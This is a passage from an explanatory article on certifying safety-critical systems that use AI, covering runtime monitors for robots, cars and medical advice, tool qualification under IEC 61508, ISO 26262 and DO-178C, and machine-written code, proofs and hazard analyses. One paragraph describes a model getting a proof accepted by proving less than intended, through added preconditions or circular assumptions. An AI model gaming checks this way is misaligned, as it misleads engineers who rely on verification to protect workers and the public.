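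A simple program on the safety island decides whether to mute the protection based on what the AI detects. If the AI misses a worker, the program will correctly follow its rules and switch off the protection at the wrong moment. Another program checks for blocked cameras, failing lights and images unlike those used in training, but it may not detect that the AI has missed a person in a clear picture. ISO 13849-1, the machinery standard, requires that muting a safety function does not reduce the safety it provides. The AI's detection therefore needs the same kind of evidence as if the AI performed the stop itself, which is the requirement a separate monitor was meant to avoid.

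### Fraunhofer's robot arm and a car with two driving systems

A research project for the Japanese company Hitachi stays closer to the original design. *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes a simulated robot arm that moves a workpiece to a target while a person enters its workspace. The institute trained the arm's path planner by reinforcement learning, then surrounded the planner with protective measures that it calls an AI Safety Envelope.

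The team ran 10,000 simulated scenarios and counted how many ended safely and how many ended with the workpiece in place. Each protective measure improved safety, and combining them all improved it further. But the arm failed to finish some tasks that the planner alone would have completed safely. Fraunhofer IKS considers the lost productivity acceptable.

The project did not produce a certificate, and its planner was not a general-purpose model because it was trained for one task. Even if all 10,000 scenarios had ended safely, they would have shown only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate in simulation was below about 1 in 3,300. Kreutz, Beck and colleagues (2026) describe the same work in *Architectural Mitigation of Control AI Risk Factors for Safe Human-Robot-Collaboration* and note that research on safety architectures for AI control functions is still sparse.

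In January 2026, NVIDIA presented driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA that runs two systems in parallel. A large end-to-end AI model turns camera images into driving decisions, and a conventional driving system acts as a safeguard. The human driver remains responsible for watching the road.

The ASIL D certificates for NVIDIA's vehicle operating system cover the platform, not the driving decisions of either system. The conventional system also has a much harder job than the robot arm's safety controller, because it has to recognise pedestrians and predict what they will do. Nobody could plausibly call it perfect, so Littlewood and Rushby's bound does not apply. Two differently built systems may still make the car safer, but showing by how much requires evidence about how often both fail together.

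### Can a lower-rated monitor serve an ASIL D function?

A monitor with a lower rating would be cheaper to develop. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, propose one in their FAME framework to catch "silent failures", in which an AI system gives a confident wrong answer without an error message. They suggest that ISO 26262 decomposition allows an AI component with an ASIL D function to work with a simpler monitor rated, for example, at ASIL B.

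In FAME, engineers write safety rules in a mathematical language, and a program turns them into monitoring software. The experiment's rule required the car's neural network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang tested the monitor in a driving simulator with 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones involving rain, fog, glare and partly hidden pedestrians. The network broke the rule in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor detected 29 of these failures. It raised no false alarms in the ordinary scenarios.

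These results are promising for a monitor that uses less than 0.1% of the network's computing time. In one scenario, glare made a tracked pedestrian vanish from the network's output for 12 frames, and the monitor flagged the disappearance as impossible. However, the monitor missed two of 31 failures, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 21%, so the experiment cannot support an ASIL D claim.

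The permitted splits do not support the claim about ratings either. An ASIL B monitor requires the AI component to be ASIL B too, and if the AI component has no ASIL, the monitor needs ASIL D. ISO 26262 does accept an ASIL B mechanism under an ASIL D requirement when it only reveals a hidden fault in another protective mechanism, but FAME's monitor is itself the main protection against the network's errors. This reading is consistent with aircraft guidelines, which, according to Littlewood and Rushby, allow a system at Level A, the strictest level in aviation, to use a Level C main channel with a monitor only if the monitor is Level A.

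The monitor in the experiment is also not fully independent of the network, because it relies largely on the network's output. It can detect that a tracked pedestrian has disappeared, but it cannot detect someone the network never detected. In the two missed cases, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang propose a new rule that would prohibit the network from classifying a real pedestrian as a statue. The simulator has a record of which objects are pedestrians, so it can check this rule. A car on the road would need another way to recognise pedestrians, and that method would have to meet ASIL D.

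The framework can still serve as an additional safeguard and help find weaknesses in a network. Yang and Wang acknowledge that it works only as well as its rules and that they tested it in a single simulated setting.

### Hazards that no simple rule detects

A monitor can enforce limits on speed, force and distance because sensors can measure them. Other hazards depend on an action's context and consequences. The model could stay within every limit and still place a heavy box so that it falls an hour later, hand someone a bottle of acid instead of water, or leave a sharp tool where a colleague will reach without looking. A monitor that could detect such mistakes would have to interpret the task almost as well as the model does, and would be just as hard to certify.

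Even when a hazard can be measured, engineers have to choose the right quantity to monitor. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Littlewood and Rushby explain that a monitor checked for low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its warnings unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. They suggest monitoring the distribution of fuel between the tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier. A builder who wants to limit what a general-purpose model does has to make the same choice for each hazard, and the list of hazards grows with every task the model is given.

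### Systems that cannot simply stop

The robot arm is a favourable case because stopping usually makes it safe, but not always. An arm that stops while pressing someone's hand against the bench should release the hand, and one that loses power must not drop its load.

An aircraft cannot stop in the air. The F-16's recovery function works because flying upwards is safe for long enough to hand control back. If a model were flying an aircraft with several failed systems, the recovery function would have to land it, so it would no longer be simple. A self-driving car may be able to pull over, but stopping in a tunnel or on a level crossing creates a new danger. In these cases, a certified fallback has to do a large part of the model's job, which reduces the benefit of using an uncertified model.

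### Advice to people

A monitor can check even less when the model gives advice. If a model recommends a drug to a doctor, a certified program could block any dose above the maximum, such as a tenfold overdose, and check the patient's recorded allergies. But it could not catch a normal dose of the wrong drug without making its own diagnosis.

*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) discusses monitors that check a language model's answers against rules from the field where it is used. If an answer breaks a rule, the monitor makes the model try again or give no answer. Withholding an answer isn't always safe, since a patient may need treatment immediately. Ferrando argues that certification frameworks would have to change before they could accept evidence gathered while a system is running as a complement to traditional verification.

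The doctor can reject bad advice, but is not an independent channel the way a laser scanner is. A doctor who has seen the model give a hundred good answers will probably check the next one less carefully, and a convincing explanation can make a wrong answer harder to notice. To count the doctor's review as a safeguard, a hospital would have to measure how often doctors catch the model's dangerous errors under normal working conditions, including at the end of a night shift.

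## Can an uncertified model help to build certified software?

In the third role from the robot example, a model writes the software for the robot arm's stop function but never runs in the factory itself. Engineers can spend months checking that software before any robot runs it, whereas a doctor may have only minutes to check a model's advice. Safety engineers call software in this third role a support tool, and they already use many tools that nobody has certified, such as the ordinary text editors in which they write SIL 3 programs. The standards grade a tool by the harm that an undetected error in its output could do, so they do not exclude an uncertified model from the start.

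### How the standards grade tools

IEC 61508 has three classes of support tool. EL-Sayed (2024), in *IEC 61508*, a talk on tool qualification, describes them as follows:

- T1 tools produce nothing that can end up in the finished program. Examples are text editors and requirements databases.
- T2 tools test or verify the program, as static analysers do. They can overlook an error but can't create one.
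- T3 tools produce output that can become part of the program. The usual example is a compiler, which translates source code into machine code.

A general-purpose model can belong to any of these classes. It is T1 when it drafts requirements, T2 when it writes tests and T3 when it writes the stop controller. For a T3 tool, engineers need evidence that it conforms to its specification or documentation, and they have to qualify each new version. A general-purpose model has no specification for writing stop controllers, and its provider may replace it within months. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) argues that code generation with such models would need the strictest category of qualification because the code might contain bugs.

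That is true only if engineers use the code without checking it thoroughly. ISO 26262, the car standard, makes this explicit by asking whether a tool error could affect safety and how likely someone is to detect it. itemis' *Tool qualification* gives the resulting tool confidence levels (TCL):

| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that the error will be detected | Result |
|---|---|---|
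| No | Any | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes | High | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes | Medium | TCL 2, qualification |
| Yes | Low | TCL 3, the most rigorous qualification |

If independent checks find every dangerous error, an unreliable tool wastes the engineers' time but doesn't endanger anyone. Compilers usually need more evidence that they are reliable because few people read the machine code they produce.

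In aviation, too, a tool needs qualification when it replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. AdaCore's *DO-330/ED-215* explains that DO-178C sets the tool qualification level by the possible impact of a tool error. Level 1 is the strictest of five and, according to Rapita Systems, requires testing nearly as rigorous as that for the most critical aircraft software.

The draft third edition of IEC 61508 also takes detection into account. The table below follows the draft as EL-Sayed presented it in November 2024, and applies to tools that generate part of a safety function. Each number, from 1 to 4, is the grade of evidence that the tool needs.

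| Level of the safety function | Errors are detected in the tool's own output | Errors are detected only in data derived from that output | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| SIL 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| SIL 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| SIL 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

For the arm's SIL 2 stop function, a builder who thoroughly checks the source code the model writes would need no further evidence about the model. A builder who only tests the compiled program would probably need grade 1, which mainly involves user documentation for the tool and a plan for using it. At grade 4, IEC highly recommends evidence about the tool's architecture and tests of its modules, which a model's developer could hardly supply.

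These rules suit general-purpose models better than those in TR 5469, which has no methods for class III technology even at usage levels B1 and B2, where the AI only helps with development. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that the planned TS 22440 has an annex on qualifying AI tools.

Some researchers grade models by their autonomy as well. *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (Otten, Reis and colleagues, 2026) proposes classifying a model as high-risk if it works with high autonomy and influences safety-relevant control logic, and recommends that human oversight remain possible throughout. *Culture Clashes* (Thomas and Wagner, 2026) also considers how observable the model's output is. Observability seems more useful than autonomy for deciding how far to trust code, because engineers can still run every check on a program that a model wrote without supervision.

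### CENELEC's draft on generative AI tools

EN 50716, the railway software standard, uses the same three tool classes, and CENELEC notes in its 2026 draft amendment that AI can be part of tools in any of them. The table that grades machine learning as "not recommended" discourages railway engineers from putting a model in a signalling system, but it does not directly apply to support tools, so they may let a model write the system's code.

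The draft also asks engineers to think about reproducing a tool's results years later. If a tool relies on changing models, data or outside services, engineers should record and manage the versions. They may have to arrange this with the vendor or build their own tracking. CENELEC also suggests keeping local copies in case the vendor withdraws the tool, but the builder can do this only if it can obtain the model's weights.

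Losing the model is less serious than losing a compiler, because engineers can still read, correct and recompile the source code that the model wrote. Records of the model's use are mainly useful after someone finds an error, when engineers want to know which other code the same version wrote. For example, the hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) logs the model, its settings and a digital fingerprint of every request and answer.

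### Checking a stop controller written by a model

Suppose a model writes the arm's stop controller from a written requirement. Every 10 milliseconds, the program has to read the arm's speed and the distance to the nearest person, calculate the separation distance S using the previous section's formula, and command a stop if the person is closer than S. Braking takes 0.3 seconds at 1 metre per second and 0.6 seconds at 2 metres per second.

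The compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, for instance if the model misspells a variable name. It accepts any correctly formed program, including one that speeds up the arm when someone approaches.

Static analysis examines the code without running it. Suppose the program works in millimetres and milliseconds and stores the speed multiplied by the reaction time, here 100 milliseconds, in a variable that can hold numbers up to 65,535. At 0.6 metres per second, the product is 60,000, which fits. At 2 metres per second, it is 200,000, and the variable keeps only the remainder after division by 65,536, which is 3,392. The program then adds 3 millimetres to S instead of 200. An analyser can report the possible overflow without information about what the number means.

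Tests can find calculation errors that break no general rule. If the model used a braking time of 0.3 seconds at every speed, the program would be right at 1 metre per second. At 2 metres per second, it would wait until the person was 1.14 metres away instead of 1.92. One test at the higher speed would reveal this error, even if the program had passed every test at the lower speed.

Other errors depend on combinations that testers may never try. For example, the program might lose a stop command if someone presses the reset button in the same 10 milliseconds. To rule out such errors, engineers can write the requirement in mathematical language, with preconditions that hold before the program runs and postconditions that must hold afterwards. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) uses specifications like this to instruct a language model. The model then writes a proof along with the program,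 and a proof checker verifies every step by fixed rules. The proof covers all inputs that satisfy the preconditions, and the checker rejects any mistaken step, however convincing the model's explanation is.

A model could still get a proof accepted by proving less than the engineers wanted. It might add a precondition that nobody is near the arm, or assume what it was supposed to prove. Engineers should therefore store the specification where the model can't change it and set the checker to reject unproven assumptions. They also have to make the specification complete. If it only requires the arm to "stop whenever someone is closer than S", with no deadline, a program that never lets the arm move would satisfy it, and so would one that takes ten seconds to answer.

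The proof checker is a T2 tool, because a fault in it could make it accept an invalid proof. The compiler could also introduce errors after the proof, so the builder needs evidence for both tools. But a proof checker can have a small core that does a fixed job and rarely changes, so qualifying it is far more realistic than qualifying the model. In aviation, an applicant can also get credit for mathematical proofs. The US regulator, the FAA, recognises DO-333, DO-178C's supplement on formal methods, in *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017).

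None of the four checks can detect a wrong specification. Suppose the engineers measured a braking time of 0.3 seconds at 1 metre per second with an empty gripper, but the arm needs 0.5 seconds when it carries a heavy part. S should be 1.31 metres, but the specification gives 0.89. The program compiles, the analyser finds no fault, the tests check for 0.89 and the proof shows that the program uses 0.89 in every case. The stop begins 42 centimetres too late. To find the mistake, someone has to measure the real arm while it carries a heavy part.

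### When one model writes both code and tests

Tests are less useful if their author has misunderstood the requirement in the same way as the programmer. A model might take "distance to the nearest person" to mean the distance from the robot's base, when the engineers meant the distance from the moving gripper. If the model also writes the tests, they may repeat the mistake, and the wrong program will pass.

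Suppose the model misreads the requirement in 10 of every 1,000 programs, and tests written by an independent engineer reveal nine in ten of these mistakes. One program in 1,000 then keeps the mistake. If the model also writes the tests and repeats its misreading half the time, 5.5 programs in 1,000 keep the mistake, and adding more tests based on the same misreading would not reveal it.

Using a second model gives only partial independence. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of several hundred language models and found that, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. People share mistakes as well. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 programs that students had written separately from one specification, and found that the programs failed together more often than they would have if their faults had been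 independent.

Railway projects already separate the people who write software from those who test it, but this separation is worth little if both groups use the same model. The builder can reduce this problem by having an engineer write the most important tests from the requirement before seeing the code. CENELEC's planned guidance on AI tools includes the independence of roles.

A shared error can also arise when a model translates code for another checker. In *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems*, Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) considered three versions of emergency braking software with deliberate faults. In one, the car accelerates when it detects a pedestrian. In their workflow, a language model turns the code into a diagram of events, and an ordinary program checks that the events come in the right order. This check is dependable,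 but it examines the diagram, not the code. If the model draws what the programmer evidently intended instead of what the code does, a faulty program could pass.

### Machine-written proofs

Models can already write many programs that pass a proof checker. In 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues gave existing language models thousands of formal specifications. The models produced verified programs for 82% of the specifications in Dafny (a language designed for such proofs), 44% in a version of Rust and 27% in Lean. A failed attempt wastes time but is not dangerous, because the checker rejects it.

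The method also works on a much larger scale: in 2026, teams of AI agents wrote computer-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems.

Mathematicians agree on what such a theorem means, and proving it requires no measurement. But the proof about the stop controller depends on premises about braking times, walking speeds and what the scanner can detect. Engineers have to measure these, and some change after the proof is finished, for example when the brake wears or the factory starts using heavier parts.

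### Hazard analysis and safety requirements

Engineers may also want a model to help with the specification, starting with the hazard analysis. A tool for requirements or design that generates no code is classed as T1, so under the 2010 edition it needs no qualification. EL-Sayed criticises this because an error in such a tool can still affect safety. The draft third edition exempts tools whose errors have a negligible impact compared with human errors, but a model writing a hazard analysis probably does not meet that description. The tool rules are most lenient for hazard analysis and strictest for generated code, even though engineers have good checks for code and may not notice an omission in a hazard analysis until someone is hurt.

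The largest experiment so far suggests that models should not do hazard analysis alone. For *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 hazard analyses from car projects and tested nine language models on 1,000 of them. All the analyses concern a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The models had to describe the danger, then rate its severity, how often the situation occurs and how well people could control it. A fixed table converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

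Given three worked examples, the models almost always identified who was at risk, scoring at least 0.95 out of 1. They did much worse at describing how the danger arises in the given situation, with a best score of 0.20. The best model assigned the right ASIL in 53% of cases. No model scored above 0.26 on a measure that gives rare levels as much weight as common ones. A few simple rules based on details such as speed and weather scored 0.17, beating 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompting method.

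The most dangerous error was to give no ASIL to a case that needed one. The models did this in 14.9% of the cases that experts had rated ASIL A, B or C. When the team told them to write out their reasoning first, the rate rose to 41.0%. An engineer who accepted such a rating would develop the function under ordinary quality procedures, and no later check of the code would reveal the missing safety requirement.

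Some errors would only make development more expensive. In one case, a pedestrian was crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down. The experts chose ASIL B because the driver had a good chance of avoiding the collision, but a model assigned the stricter ASIL D, based mainly on the severity of the injury.

The benchmark covers only one kind of malfunction, and stronger models have appeared since. The experts' ratings are partly subjective, though the two engineers who reviewed each case agreed about 90% of the time. The earlier results that Siddique collects were also mixed. In one experiment, 64% of a model's answers about hazards contained something useful. In another, 19% to 37% of the scenarios from four models were valid. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 listed.

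A conventional program can make a model's analysis more systematic. The tool that Tetteh and colleagues built creates four questions about every command. For the robot's "stop" command, the questions would cover what happens if the command is missing, comes without need, comes at the wrong time or ends too soon. The model must answer each question by describing a danger or explaining why there is none. But the model also lists the controllers and commands, so the program creates no questions about a controller that the model leaves out. With models from five vendors, results still varied widely, from 45 to 183 unsafe commands per system.

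### How engineers should use a model's list of hazards

A model's list of hazards can also influence the engineers who review it, an effect Siddique calls the "competence shadow". Checking each entry is easy, while looking for missing hazards is open-ended and shows no visible progress. Siddique estimates that engineers who start with such a list spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking its entries. They may also doubt hazards they noticed that the model did not list, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the analysis.

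The theory rests mostly on research in other fields, and the percentages are Siddique's estimates, not measurements. In one cited experiment with 758 consultants, people who used AI for a task beyond its abilities did 19 percentage points worse than people who worked without it.

Suppose engineers working alone would find 80% of the hazards and a model would find 50%, and that whether one finds a hazard is independent of whether the other does. If they work separately and the engineers combine the lists, the result contains 90% of the hazards. But if reading the model's list first reduces the engineers' own share to 60%, the combined list contains only 80%, the same as the engineers would have found alone. If their share falls below 60%, the analysis is worse than it would have been without the model.

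Siddique therefore wants assessors to qualify both the tool and the way people work with it. Engineers can avoid much of the problem by finishing their own analysis before they ask the model what is missing. For the robot arm, the model might then suggest that the gripper could be carrying a heavy part when the arm has to stop. The engineers could check this with a few measurements, which would show that the braking time in their specification was wrong.
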